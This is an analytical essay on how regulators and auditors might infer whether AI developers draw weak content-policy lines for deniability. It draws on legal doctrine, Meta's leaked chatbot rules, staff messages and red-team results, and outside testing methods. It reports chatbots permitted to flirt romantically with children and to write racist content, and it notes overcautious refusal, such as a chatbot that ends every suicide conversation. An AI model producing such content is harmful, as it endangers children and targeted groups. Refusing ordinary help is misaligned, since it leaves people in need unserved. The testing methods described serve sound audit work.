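A company may also draw a loose line in good faith to protect free expression. A ban on altering any image of a living person would stop many deepfakes, but it would also stop a cartoon of the prime minister. American courts protect even vicious parody of public figures, so allowing it is not in itself evidence of bad faith. A line may also be loose because the harm is hard to define. Researchers disagreed about which Grok images were intimate, and they would probably disagree more about "harassment" or "extremism".

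Failures also look more obvious in hindsight. Suppose the managers of a new image tool receive 200 warnings before launch, and four come true. Investigators will later read those four warnings. To judge the managers fairly, they would also have to read the other 196 and ask whether anything set the four apart at the time.

A strict line is equally weak evidence of a company's intent. xAI's published policy banned pornographic depictions of people, and xAI told the Canadian regulator that users bore primary responsibility for what they generated. A strict rule that a company rarely enforces supports this argument, because any harmful image then counts as the user's breach. This does not show that xAI wrote the ban to shift responsibility to users.

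Companies can also be strict where it costs them no revenue. Few customers pay for help with nerve gas, so refusing to provide it is weak evidence of how a developer would treat a harmful request that brings in money. A developer can even draw a strict line for deniability. If a chatbot ends every conversation at the first mention of suicide, nobody can quote it giving bad advice, but a person who needs to talk about suicide can't do so.

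### Buell's argument for examining intent

When people know what a law punishes, they may give up the harmful conduct, and then the law has worked. But they may instead change the conduct so that it does the same damage just outside the rule. Samuel Buell, a law professor at Duke University, calls this a failure of law in *Good Faith and Law Evasion* (2011), and he finds serious faults in the usual responses.

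Legislators can tolerate the evasion, but this is a mistake if much of the harmful activity is near the edge of the rule or will move there. They can keep writing new narrow rules, which is expensive and may still leave them behind the evaders. Or they can write a broad standard, which will cover some people who deserve no punishment and give enforcers a lot of discretion. Buell prefers a legal doctrine that identifies evasive actors, and he thinks the best way to do this is to ask about their state of mind. He argues that the law already does so through some good faith doctrines and could do it more.

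Buell was writing about criminal and corporate law, but X's January fix can illustrate his argument. A regulator could accept X's ban on putting real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis" and tolerate other garments, add garments to the list as users found them, or ban all "sexualised" images, which would also catch swimwear retailers. It could also ask why X's staff chose those words. They wrote a poor rule if they named bikinis because the complaints were about bikinis, but they evaded the rule's purpose if they knew that users would switch to other garments and wanted them to. No public evidence shows which happened.

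One possible test of what the staff knew is the state of mind that courts call consciousness of wrongdoing, which Buell (2006) describes in *Novel Criminal Fraud*. It means knowing that other people would judge the conduct wrong, which is easier to prove than knowing that it is illegal. Buell argues that someone who knowingly violates prevailing norms by deceiving others in a new way is as blameworthy as someone who commits a fraud the law has already described.

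*Culpability and Modern Crime* (Buell, 2015) applies the idea to fraud, extortion, bribery and sexual assault. These crimes all occur within activities people otherwise welcome, such as selling, negotiating, politics and sex. In borderline cases, Buell would punish only people who had some notice that their conduct was wrong, unless the law explicitly punishes negligence. The test seems to suit content policies, because answering questions is also welcome and a harmful answer can look much like a helpful one.

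The comparison is limited because Buell's 2006 theory concerns fraud, which requires deception that causes or threatens harm. A developer that honestly publishes a loose policy may not deceive anyone. Buell also recommends the test for judging conduct afterwards, and thinks it would be risky to write it into the rules that people must follow.

### Badges of guilt

Courts have to infer a person's state of mind because nobody can observe it. Buell calls the evidence "badges of guilt", meaning signs that someone hid part of the truth about their conduct to avoid disapproval. The idea dates back at least to Twyne's Case of 1601, in which a debtor, Pearce, transferred all his possessions to one creditor, Twyne, while he still owed money to another. Twyne let Pearce keep control of them. Lord Coke, who reported the case, advised anyone accepting such a transfer to do it publicly and in front of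 the neighbours, because "secrecy is a mark of fraud".

Buell's modern example is a commodities broker who knew a client was about to place a large order and bought futures for himself first. No specific exchange rule prohibited this, but in 1985 a federal appeals court treated it as fraud. The broker had traded in an unusual way that misled the market and used an account with a deliberately obscure name, and his accomplice had ordered the account's records deleted. The court said that because of this concealment, it did not have to decide whether the same trades would have been criminal if made openly. Another appeals court reversed a stock manipulation conviction partly because the defendant had bought his shares conspicuously on the open market.

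The prosecution of tax planners associated with the accounting firm KPMG comes closest to creative compliance. Tax planners are allowed to exploit loopholes, so prosecutors had to show that these planners did not believe theirs were valid. According to the indictment, the planners privately expected their tax shelters to fail in court but wrote optimistic opinion letters to clients. The indictment also alleges that they chose not to register the shelters with the tax authority because they feared scrutiny, and that one told colleagues not to let clients keep a presentation that revealed a transaction's true purpose.

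Buell distinguishes active concealment from silence, which often means little because markets do not expect complete openness. The distinction matters for AI. Developers have an honest reason to keep their filter settings secret, since publishing them would help people get round the filters. It would be far more suspicious for a developer to tell a regulator that its age check worked when its own tests showed that most children got past it.

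However, badges of guilt can miss people who feel no need to hide. In the first trial of two Tyco executives for looting their company, some jurors pointed to the men's efforts at concealment, but others thought that spending company money so ostentatiously counted in their favour. A second jury convicted them. The companies that used McBarnet's orphan subsidiaries also openly based their arguments on the statute. A well-advised company can also learn which documents look bad and stop writing them, so a clean record is only weak evidence of good faith.

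### Whose mind counts in a company?

The broker made his own decision, but several people usually decide where a content policy draws the line. Suppose a company launches an image editor. An engineer knows that the filter checks only for listed words. A lawyer approves the policy without seeing any test results. An executive knows that fewer refusals mean more subscriptions, and a support worker has read the first complaints. None of them knows all of this, and each can truthfully say that they approved only their own part.

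American courts have sometimes dealt with this through the collective knowledge doctrine, under which a company knows the sum of what its employees know, even if no single employee knows that much (Covington, *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, 2026). The doctrine comes from a 1987 case about the Bank of New England's failure to report large cash withdrawals. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* quotes the appeals court's reasoning that "corporations compartmentalize knowledge", so the combined parts make up what the corporation knows. Most courts that have considered the doctrine have accepted it, but they rarely use it. Critics quoted in NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* object that it could let courts punish a company for mere negligence in handling information.

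The objection is stronger when the question is about deniability. Between them, the engineer knew about the filter and the executive knew about the revenue, so the company could have foreseen what would happen, but this doesn't show that anyone chose it. To conclude that the line was placed for deniability, an investigator needs evidence that someone kept the weak filter because it was weak.

But dropping the doctrine altogether would create another problem. Mihailis Diamantis points out in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that if prosecutors have to find one employee with a guilty mind, companies have a reason to keep individual employees from learning too much. He adds that a very large company can do this with little effort, because information disperses in any large operation.

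A different approach looks at how the company's systems work. The High Court of Australia considered this approach in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), which concerned a college that earned fees from government-funded student loans. The college removed safeguards against enrolling people who were unsuitable or did not realise they were enrolling, even though it knew about those risks. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* reports that the court unanimously found the conduct unconscionable, and also found the acting chief executive liable as an accessory.

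Two of the judges endorsed reasoning close to a theory called systems intentionality. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, argues that a corporation's state of mind exists in its systems, policies and practices and can be read from them, so an investigator need not find one guilty individual. Bant developed the theory, so she is not a neutral judge of its success, and she accepts that much depends on how later courts read the case. Cheong finds that English law still has no stable framework for this kind of dispersed fault.

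The Australian reasoning could help with content policies. Suppose a developer records a violation only when the user confesses, as in the earlier voice-cloning example, and keeps that definition after learning that it catches almost nobody. The definition is then evidence of what the developer wants, whoever wrote it. But nearly any harmful system looks intentional once someone traces how it works, and companies inherit many procedures that nobody really chose. The college case was easier because the college had the safeguards, knew what they prevented and removed them.

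Finding that a company acted in bad faith does not settle whom to punish. Buell (2017), in *The Responsibility Gap in Corporate Crime*, discusses Wells Fargo, which fired more than 5,000 employees for opening accounts that customers had not requested. The chief executive had approved the pay system that encouraged this and had perhaps received a couple of warnings, but no evidence showed that he directed the fraud. Buell thinks criminal law cannot fairly punish managers like him, and that governments should change how they design and regulate large corporations.

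### When a company avoids finding out

Someone who suspects the truth and takes care not to confirm it is wilfully blind, and courts can treat that person as if they knew. *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech* (Savage and McCrary, 2012) explains that the US Supreme Court expressly approved this doctrine for the first time, but also limited it, in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case. A manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The court held that a defendant must believe a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so ignoring a known risk is not enough.

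Suppose an engineer suspects that an image tool will undress real people and proposes a test, but a manager cancels it because the company would have to disclose the result. The cancellation could well satisfy both requirements. A small developer that never thought of running the test would satisfy neither.

Companies often fail to measure whether their safeguards work, usually for mundane reasons. Langevoort (2016) observes that businesses adopt compliance practices from each other more out of conformity than because of hard evidence. He quotes a compliance officer who said, on whether the company's programme was effective, "We haven't figured that out yet." A missing measurement is therefore a weak sign of bad faith, but cancelling one after somebody has raised a specific suspicion is a strong sign.

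### Should motive matter at all?

A rival view holds that regulators should ignore motive and judge only effects, and there are good reasons for it. If a chatbot turns a woman's photograph into a fake nude, the developer's good intentions don't make her any better off. Effects are also easier to prove than motives, particularly in a company with thousands of employees.

A motive test can also excuse people who deceive themselves. *Ordinary People and the Rationalization of Wrongdoing* (2020) discusses the American college admissions scandal, in which prosecutors charged more than fifty people. Some probably knew they were doing wrong, but others seem to have convinced themselves that this was simply how the system worked. A product team whose bonuses depend on usage could just as sincerely convince itself that a weak filter protects free expression, and it would escape blame if sincerity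 were a defence.

Tax law offers some support for this view. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer structured what was in effect a dividend as a corporate reorganisation. The Supreme Court refused the tax benefit because the transaction fell outside the statute's intent, and treated the wish to avoid tax as irrelevant. *The Intent to Avoid Tax* describes a long line of later cases in which courts said they disregarded that wish and looked at business purpose and economic effect. But "business purpose" sounds much like motive, so the courts may not have kept the two as separate as they said.

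A more radical objection is that nothing is wrong with exploiting a gap in a rule. *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong* points out that people who want to deceive often prefer a misleading truth to a lie, even when no law is involved. Loopholes might then reflect something in ordinary morality, not just a mismatch between a law's words and its aims. The legal scholar Leo Katz makes a similar argument, but Buell replies that the law of fraud rejects it and that Katz's account of morality is highly contestable. People do often prefer misleading to lying, but the person misled has still lost something, and so has the person in an image that slips past a narrowly worded filter.

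The better case for considering motive is that regulators cannot tell from effects alone whether a careful developer's filter missed a new trick or a developer wanted the trick to work. If regulators punished both equally, careful developers would protect themselves by refusing far more requests. An effects test that also penalised excessive refusals would work in principle, but nobody can yet measure both kinds of harm well.

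Knowing a company's motive also helps predict what it will do next. When the UK government closed one gap in its payroll charge, firms moved from paying bonuses in shares to paying them in fine wine. A list of specific fixes may be enough for a company that made an honest mistake, but a company that wanted the harm to continue will probably look for the next gap.

Which approach is right therefore depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether to order a repair can mostly ignore motive. One that is choosing a penalty, or deciding whether to trust the company's next promise, cannot. (General anti-avoidance rules in tax often combine both inquiries.)

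Regulators can also adjust their scrutiny to the company's incentives without having to infer its intent. Delaware Lawyer's *Drive-Through Critic* (2024) notes that courts weigh the need to police misconduct against the risk of misjudging intent. Courts defer to directors by default, but not when directors have a personal interest, as when they set their own pay. By analogy, a developer would have to justify a weak safeguard more fully when the weakness earns it money.

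### Signs, and their innocent explanations

These cases suggest signs an auditor could look for. None is conclusive, and each has an innocent explanation that the auditor should investigate before relying on the sign.

| Sign | Why it suggests a deniable line | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings before launch | Managers knew about the harm and went ahead | Staff warn about many dangers, and most never materialise |
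| Rejection of a cheap, tighter option without reasons | Managers may have wanted the gap | They had good reasons and nobody wrote them down, or the option was less cheap than it looked |
| No measurement of failures | Managers avoided figures that would oblige them to act | The harm is hard to measure, or the team is small and busy |
| A line that tracks revenue | Safeguards weaken where they would cost sales | Paying customers may have more legitimate uses and are easier to identify |
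| Repair only after publicity | Embarrassment moved the company when harm had not | News reports were its first good evidence of the scale |
| Different accounts inside and outside the company | Somebody concealed what they knew | Different people wrote them at different times from different data |

A warning matters more if it was specific, came with evidence and reached someone with the power to act. The auditor should also find out whether anyone tested the tighter line that the company rejected. If a test showed that the tighter line stopped most of the harm while causing hardly any extra refusals of legitimate requests, the company can no longer blame the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

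Revenue is harder to interpret, because almost everything a company does is connected to it. When X limited Grok's image feature to paying users, it made abusers easier to trace and also gave people a reason to subscribe. Meta's higher rates for suspected fraudsters can likewise be read as a deterrent or as a way to earn more. Comparing two products from the same company would help. If the company uses a looser threshold for the same harm in the product that earns more, and the users are otherwise similar, innocent explanations become less likely.

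Some conduct is evidence of good faith. Before launch, a developer might write down its reasons for the line, including the harm it expects from wrong refusals and from wrong answers, and what result would make it reconsider. It might measure both the harmful requests it misses and the harmless ones it refuses. It might fix a whole class of failures instead of only the wording a journalist found, or tell a regulator about a weakness the regulator would not have discovered. It might also tighten a line even though this loses customers.

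Companies can imitate some signs of good faith, especially the paperwork, as Krawiec's work on cosmetic compliance suggests. Giving up substantial revenue is more convincing because it would be an expensive way to fake good faith.

### Combining the signs

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how several weak signs can add up. Suppose an auditor starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a 20 per cent probability) that a line is deniable. For simplicity, the auditor counts careless lines as good-faith ones. These odds and all the rates below are invented, since nobody has measured how common deniable lines are.

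Each sign has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it occurs with deniable lines than with good-faith lines. Say that serious warnings before launch occur with 60 per cent of deniable lines and 30 per cent of good-faith lines, a ratio of 2. Unexplained rejection of a cheap, tighter option occurs with 45 per cent and 15 per cent, a ratio of 3. The auditor multiplies the odds by both ratios:

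(1 / 4) × 2 × 3 = 6 / 4

Odds of 6 to 4 that a line was placed for deniability mean a probability of 6 / (6 + 4), or 60 per cent. The auditor then learns that the company repaired the problem promptly. If 20 per cent of companies with deniable lines do this, and 60 per cent of companies with good-faith lines do, the auditor multiplies the odds by 20/60, or one third. The odds fall to 2 to 4, and the probability to 33 per cent.

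The same calculation is easier to follow with 5,000 imaginary lines:

| Lines remaining | Deniable | Good-faith | Share that are deniable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| With serious warnings | 600 | 1,200 | 33% |
| And an unexplained rejection | 270 | 180 | 60% |
| And a prompt repair | 54 | 108 | 33% |

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting odds. An auditor who began at even odds would reach 86 per cent after the two suspicious signs and 67 per cent after the repair. One who began at 1 to 9 would reach 40 per cent and then 18 per cent. People who distrust AI companies and people who admire them can therefore agree about every document and still reach different conclusions. An auditor should state the starting odds so that readers can substitute their own.

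Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent within each group, meaning that one sign doesn't make another more likely once the auditor knows which kind of line it is. Often they aren't independent. For example, a rushed launch can produce both suspicious signs above, because managers in a hurry may override warnings and write down no reasons for anything.

To correct for this, the auditor should ask how much the second sign adds once the first is known. Suppose that, among lines with serious warnings, unexplained rejections are equally common for deniable and good-faith lines. The second ratio is then 1 instead of 3, so the probability stays at 33 per cent after both signs. An auditor who multiplied by 3 anyway would have reached 60 per cent by counting the same rush twice. The prompt repair then lowers the correct figure from 33 to 14 per cent. Auditors can easily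 make the same mistake with sources. A leaked memo, a newspaper article about the memo and a lawsuit that quotes the article are one piece of evidence.

### Naming the standard of proof

Whether 60 per cent is enough depends on the consequences of the finding. Most civil cases use the balance of probabilities, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not, so 60 per cent would be enough. It would fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, and probably also of the "clear and convincing evidence" that American courts require for some serious civil claims, though courts set no official percentage for either standard. The 33 per cent estimate after the prompt repair would meet none of these standards, but it could still justify asking the company for more documents.

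An auditor should state the standard of proof used for each claim separately. The auditor might write that it is beyond reasonable doubt that the filter failed, that managers more likely than not knew this by March, and that the evidence does not establish why they left it in place. A regulator could use that finding to order a repair and perhaps to penalise the delay, but not to accuse the company of choosing the filter for deniability.

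## What have internal records shown about how lines were drawn?

An auditor needs to see what a company's staff wrote at the time to find out why it left a weak safeguard in place, but outsiders seldom can. The best documented case among AI chatbots is Meta's. Reuters obtained a copy of its internal rules in 2025, and a lawsuit by New Mexico then made staff messages and test results public. Meta has confirmed that the rules are genuine. The messages are excerpts chosen by the state's lawyers, and the state's account of what they prove is an allegation. The court has made only a few findings about chatbots.

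### The rules Meta gave its staff

In August 2025, Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defines what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters text, reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the rules.

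The rules describe what a chatbot may produce, which is not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" output. This distinction is sensible, because a contractor who checks thousands of answers has to know which ones to mark as violations, and a clumsy answer usually isn't one. But a low minimum does more damage in a training guide than in a published policy, because the model learns from the answers that contractors pass, even if nobody at the company thought those answers ideal.

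The rules set a very low minimum standard for minors. They allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children and to praise a child's looks in intimate terms. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. As Reuters quotes it, that prohibition doesn't cover teenagers from 13 to 17, though another part of the document may have.

Other passages combined a ban with a wide exception. The rules prohibited hate speech but let the chatbot write statements demeaning people for characteristics such as race. One example they listed as acceptable was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. This exception seems to defeat the purpose of the ban. The rules also allowed false statements if the chatbot acknowledged that they were untrue. For example, Meta AI could write an article claiming that a living member of the British royal family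 had a sexually transmitted infection if it added a disclaimer. Meta did not comment on either example.

The people who drafted the rules drew some lines carefully. A disclaimer was not enough to make sexualised images of Taylor Swift acceptable. The rules said the model should reject two such requests outright, and suggested answering a third with a picture of Swift holding an enormous fish. For violence against adults, they permitted punches and kicks but not death or gore. This detail suggests that somebody had thought about where many of the lines should go, which makes it a little harder to believe that the passages on children were an accident, though it doesn't show that anybody thought about every example.

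### Error or choice

After Reuters sent questions, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He said the policies prohibited content that sexualises children, but acknowledged that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to share the new version.

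Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports a second explanation from a Meta representative, who said the passages were hypotheticals and not actual policy. This defence is weak because the examples in a training guide show contractors what to accept, whether or not a user ever typed them.

The claim of error is stronger. Bad examples can get into a long document with many authors, and a lawyer who approves 200 pages may not have read each example closely. But staff from several departments approved the rules, and Meta corrected them only when a reporter asked. Markey (2025), a US senator, also raised the timing of the correction in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He asked how the company adds examples to the document, who approves them, and whether its safety testers use it. Hawley (2025), another senator, demanded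 every draft and marked-up version, and asked who had approved the rules and how long they were in effect.

Those drafts would probably show whether Meta's explanation is right, which the final text can't. The explanation is right if one person added the examples in a late edit that nobody reviewed. But if the examples stayed in through several rounds of comments from people who understood them, somebody chose to include them.

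### The staff messages filed in New Mexico

Meta's chatbot records came out of a lawsuit that New Mexico filed in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, shortly before Meta released its companion chatbots in early 2024. Meta argued that chatbots were irrelevant to the case and that producing the records four months before trial was "entirely infeasible". The state won this dispute at a hearing on 7 November 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

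Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal Meta messages, made public on 26 January 2026, in which some of the company's most senior safety staff raised objections. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it advisable or defensible to offer adults romantic AI characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this because it sexualised minors. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought Meta's approach to sexualised companions was unwise and worried that sexual interactions might become the main thing teenagers used them for.

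These were specific warnings from people whose job was to give them. It is less clear what Zuckerberg did with them. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable safeguards. But the documents cited in the filing include no messages or memos that he wrote, so his views come from other people:

- In a message from February 2024, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers. He also thought adults should not be able to use under-18 characters for romance.
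- A summary of a meeting on 20 February recorded that he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations about sex.
- In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, and that staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use.

The parental controls would have let parents turn the chatbots off. One of the two employees wrote that they had pushed hard for this, but that the leaders of the generative AI group "pushed back stating Mark decision". This is third-hand evidence, because the employee was repeating what the leaders said Zuckerberg had decided. It may well be accurate, but managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to end an argument, and an email from Zuckerberg or his sworn testimony would be much better evidence. The message also doesn't include his reasons.

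Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 characters for romance.

Meta has a good point about adults having romantic exchanges with underage characters. Sinha and Davis objected to these exchanges, and according to the February message, Zuckerberg agreed with them. The state has the stronger argument on parental controls and on romance chatbots for teenagers. The ban described in the February message also covers only explicit conversations with younger teenagers, so it leaves out non-explicit romance and older teenagers.

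The rules that Reuters saw eighteen months later were similar. They allowed romantic conversation with children, and the quoted limit on sexual description protected only those under 13. The resemblance makes simple error less likely, but it isn't proof. None of the quoted messages mentions the standards, and the drafting history could still clear Meta.

Meta eventually announced plans for parental controls in October 2025, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until the controls were ready. The suspension came about a week before the messages became public and shortly before the trial. Meta may have been keeping a promise, preparing for court, or both.

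### The red-team results

At the trial in February 2026, the state presented the results of internal tests from June 2025. They were run by a red team, testers who deliberately try to make a product misbehave before release. The chatbot broke Meta's content policies in 66.8, 63.6 and 54.8 per cent of tests in three categories. Meta replied that these results were why it never launched the product.

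News headlines presented the same tests differently. New York University (NYU), whose professor Damon McCoy testified as an expert in the state's case, used *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, while Axios used *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). A reader of the NYU headline could easily assume that the tests measured chatbots children were already using.

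A failure rate of 66.8 per cent means that red teams trying to get forbidden content usually succeeded, which is a poor result for any product that teenagers might use. Because red teams choose difficult requests, the figure does not imply that two in three ordinary conversations would go wrong.

Nearly every record in the case supports two readings:

| Record | Reading against Meta | Reading in Meta's favour | What would help decide |
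|---|---|---|---|
| Content standards | Several departments approved romantic conversations with children | A long document contained mistakes, which Meta removed | Drafts of the passages and comments on them |
| Staff objections | Senior staff warned of the harm and the company went ahead | Staff could object freely, and Zuckerberg reportedly shared one of their main objections | A record of what Meta decided on each objection, and why |
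| Parental controls | Meta rejected an obvious safeguard | Meta may have had practical reasons, and it later announced such controls | Estimates of cost and delay from early 2024 |
| Red-team results | Meta knew its chatbot failed badly | Meta tested the product and held it back | Whether the chatbots already in use had the same weaknesses |

An internal record of a danger can be read in two ways, because a company has to look for a danger before it can record it. The same page proves both that the company knew and that it was trying to find out. What the company did next usually matters more than the record itself. Meta says it held back a product because of its red-team results. If that is right, those results are the best evidence in Meta's favor of all the internal records, because holding back a product costs money.

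The June tests of the unreleased product would reflect much worse on Meta if its live chatbots shared that product's model or filters. Those chatbots had been available since early 2024, and teenagers could still use them for about seven months after the tests. An auditor should ask whether anyone ran the same tests on the live chatbots and, if so, what they did about the results.

### What the court relied on

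The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) declared Meta's platforms a public nuisance. Its factual finding on chatbots cites an expert's testimony about how adults and adolescents can misuse them to create sexualised interactions. The decision does not cite the content standards, the staff messages about chatbots or the red-team report.

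The judge also drew on Meta's own arguments. Meta had explained at length how teenagers get around its age checks and other safety tools, yet it expressed "exasperated surprise" that people weren't using its chatbots as instructed. The judge concluded that such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". Reaching that conclusion didn't require a leaked document, but it concerns only what Meta should have expected. The court made no finding about why Meta drew its chatbot lines where it did.

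The findings on social media relied much more on internal records. Witnesses described a report showing that Meta knew by 2018 that features such as autoplay and endless scroll were "addictive-like". An internal document from June 2019 reported that 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. A presentation from May 2020 explained how teenagers' brains make them vulnerable to novelty and reward. The court used records like these to find that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers.

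Most of these records are research reports and tests, with dates and figures, so they are easier to rely on than a message in which one employee repeats what another said about the chief executive. They show what the company knew but not why it acted, which is harder to establish.

### Selection, secrecy and privilege

Internal records can show when a company learned of a danger and which safeguards its staff proposed. They can also contradict its public statements. Meta's training rules, for example, permitted romantic conversations with children, which readers could not have guessed from its public assurances.

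But the people who release internal records choose which ones the public sees. A person who leaks a document usually wants to expose something, and a state's lawyers quote the messages that help the state. Ten alarming messages out of 10,000 about a product may or may not be typical, so Stone's complaint about cherry-picking is reasonable in principle. The usual remedy is to publish the rest of the exchange, which companies often resist. In related litigation over social media, a federal judge in California called the number of Meta's requests to seal evidence "shocking" and "ridiculous", according to Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears*.

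Legal privilege, which keeps advice between lawyer and client confidential, can prevent important records from being disclosed. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised its researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research to reduce the company's liability. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* reports that she applied the crime-fraud exception, which ends the privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. Meta called the conversations "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions".

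By contrast, a federal judge in California held that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users, as Field reported in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (2026). In July 2026 the District of Columbia's appeals court left the Washington ruling in place, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026) notes that the court held only that the ruling was not a "clear and indisputable error", which falls short of saying it was right. These disputes concerned social media research, but records about a chatbot's content rules would raise the same problem, since what an investigator can learn may depend on whether a lawyer took part in the conversation.

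### What companies learn to write down

Employees notice when colleagues' messages turn up in court. In its antitrust case against Google, the US government filed a list of chats in which staff asked each other to turn off chat history before discussing sensitive subjects. 404 Media's *Here’s 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* quotes one request as "pls turn off history".

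Lawyers give more respectable advice with a similar aim. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, filed in the Washington dispute, cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Advice to write carefully can be innocent, because employees exaggerate and speculate, and a careless joke can look like a confession years later. But if staff stop writing down their safety concerns, managers may never hear of them, and the product may become more dangerous while the records show fewer problems.

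Companies can also put more in their records. McBarnet found that British tax planners did this after Ramsay, a court case about a circle of loans and share dealings that created an artificial loss. The judges had observed that the transactions were "all over by lunch" and had no business purpose. Planners studied those remarks, then changed the timescale of later schemes and built in some gaps and contingencies. They also gave the schemes a business purpose and recorded it through what one interviewee called "careful minuting", so that a court looking for a purpose would find one in the minutes.

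An AI developer could do the same by recording a long discussion of free expression in its minutes before approving a permissive line. Such a record is hard to interpret. According to the summary of Zuckerberg's February 2024 meeting, the "narrative should be framed around" principles including choice and non-censorship. He may have held those principles sincerely, or he may have been choosing a justification that would look good. The word "narrative" hints at the second, but people in large companies use it for almost any explanation.

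Records that a company needs in order to run its product are harder to stage. A manager can stop sending candid emails, but contractors need a training guide that states what to accept if they are to judge answers consistently, and they will misapply a euphemistic one. Filter settings and test logs have the same advantage. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, called documents like Meta's standards some of the best documentation of how such systems can be expected to behave. An auditor with limited time should probably start with the training guide and its earlier versions, then read the minutes.

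### Other AI developers

Comparable records from other developers are scarce. The Canadian investigation of Grok revealed some details of xAI's filters, but they came from the company's answers to a regulator, not from staff debates. The FTC has demanded information from seven companies about chatbots that children and teenagers use. If the agency publishes what it receives, those records could allow better comparisons.

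The closest dispute at another AI developer, xAI, is over whether records still exist. In February 2026, in a lawsuit between the two companies over competition, OpenAI (2026) asked the court to find that xAI had destroyed relevant communications. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026) reports that OpenAI alleged xAI had directed employees to use messaging tools that automatically delete messages, and that they used these tools to discuss "every aspect of xAI's business". The accusation comes from a rival, and the case is not about content policy. If the accusation is true, though, any messages explaining why Grok's safety instructions left out sexual images of non-consenting adults may also be gone.

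Because so few internal records are public, it is risky to compare companies by their scandals. Meta looks worse than its competitors partly because somebody leaked its rules and because New Mexico already had a lawsuit under way when the chatbots appeared. Another developer might have drawn similar lines after similar arguments and kept the records private or deleted them, or it might have drawn much better lines.

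## Can outside tests expose a line that exists only for show?

Anyone who can open an account can question a chatbot and compare its answers with the developer's published policy, without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. A good test can show that the model's behaviour departs from the policy, and roughly how far, but not why, because a careless filter and a deliberately weak one can let through the same requests.

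Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Most of them work at a regulator, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. They tested six public chatbot products on simulated users in suicidal crisis, and some products responded harmfully in most conversations. The researchers write that they can't determine from their data whether the cause was the system prompts, the training, the product design or something else. Testers who can't tell which layer failed are even less able to tell what anyone at the company intended.

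Tests can still rule out some explanations for why a chatbot grants requests that its developer's policy prohibits. If the chatbot refuses a request in one product and grants it in another, the developer evidently knows how to make it refuse. If a rival's model handles the same request well and rarely refuses harmless ones, the developer can't easily argue that the problem is unsolved.

### Test accounts posing as minors

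To test an age limit on sexual content, a tester opens several accounts that differ only in the date of birth, some for a 14-year-old and some for a 25-year-old. The tester writes a set of conversations in advance and runs each one several times on every account, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. People who don't know which account each answer came from then grade the answers against a written standard. If both kinds of account get the same sexual content equally often, the age setting isn't limiting it.

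The tester should also open an account posing as a child who lies about their age, registering as 25 but talking about homework and teachers. This shows whether the product relies on anything besides the typed birth date.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) applied several of these elements to Grok. Between November 2025 and 22 January 2026, its testers posed as users aged 13 to 17 in the iPhone app, on the website and through the @grok account on X. They tested text, voice, images, video and companions, which are animated characters for ongoing conversations. They used free and paid plans, turned Kids Mode on and off, and registered in the app with both true and false ages.

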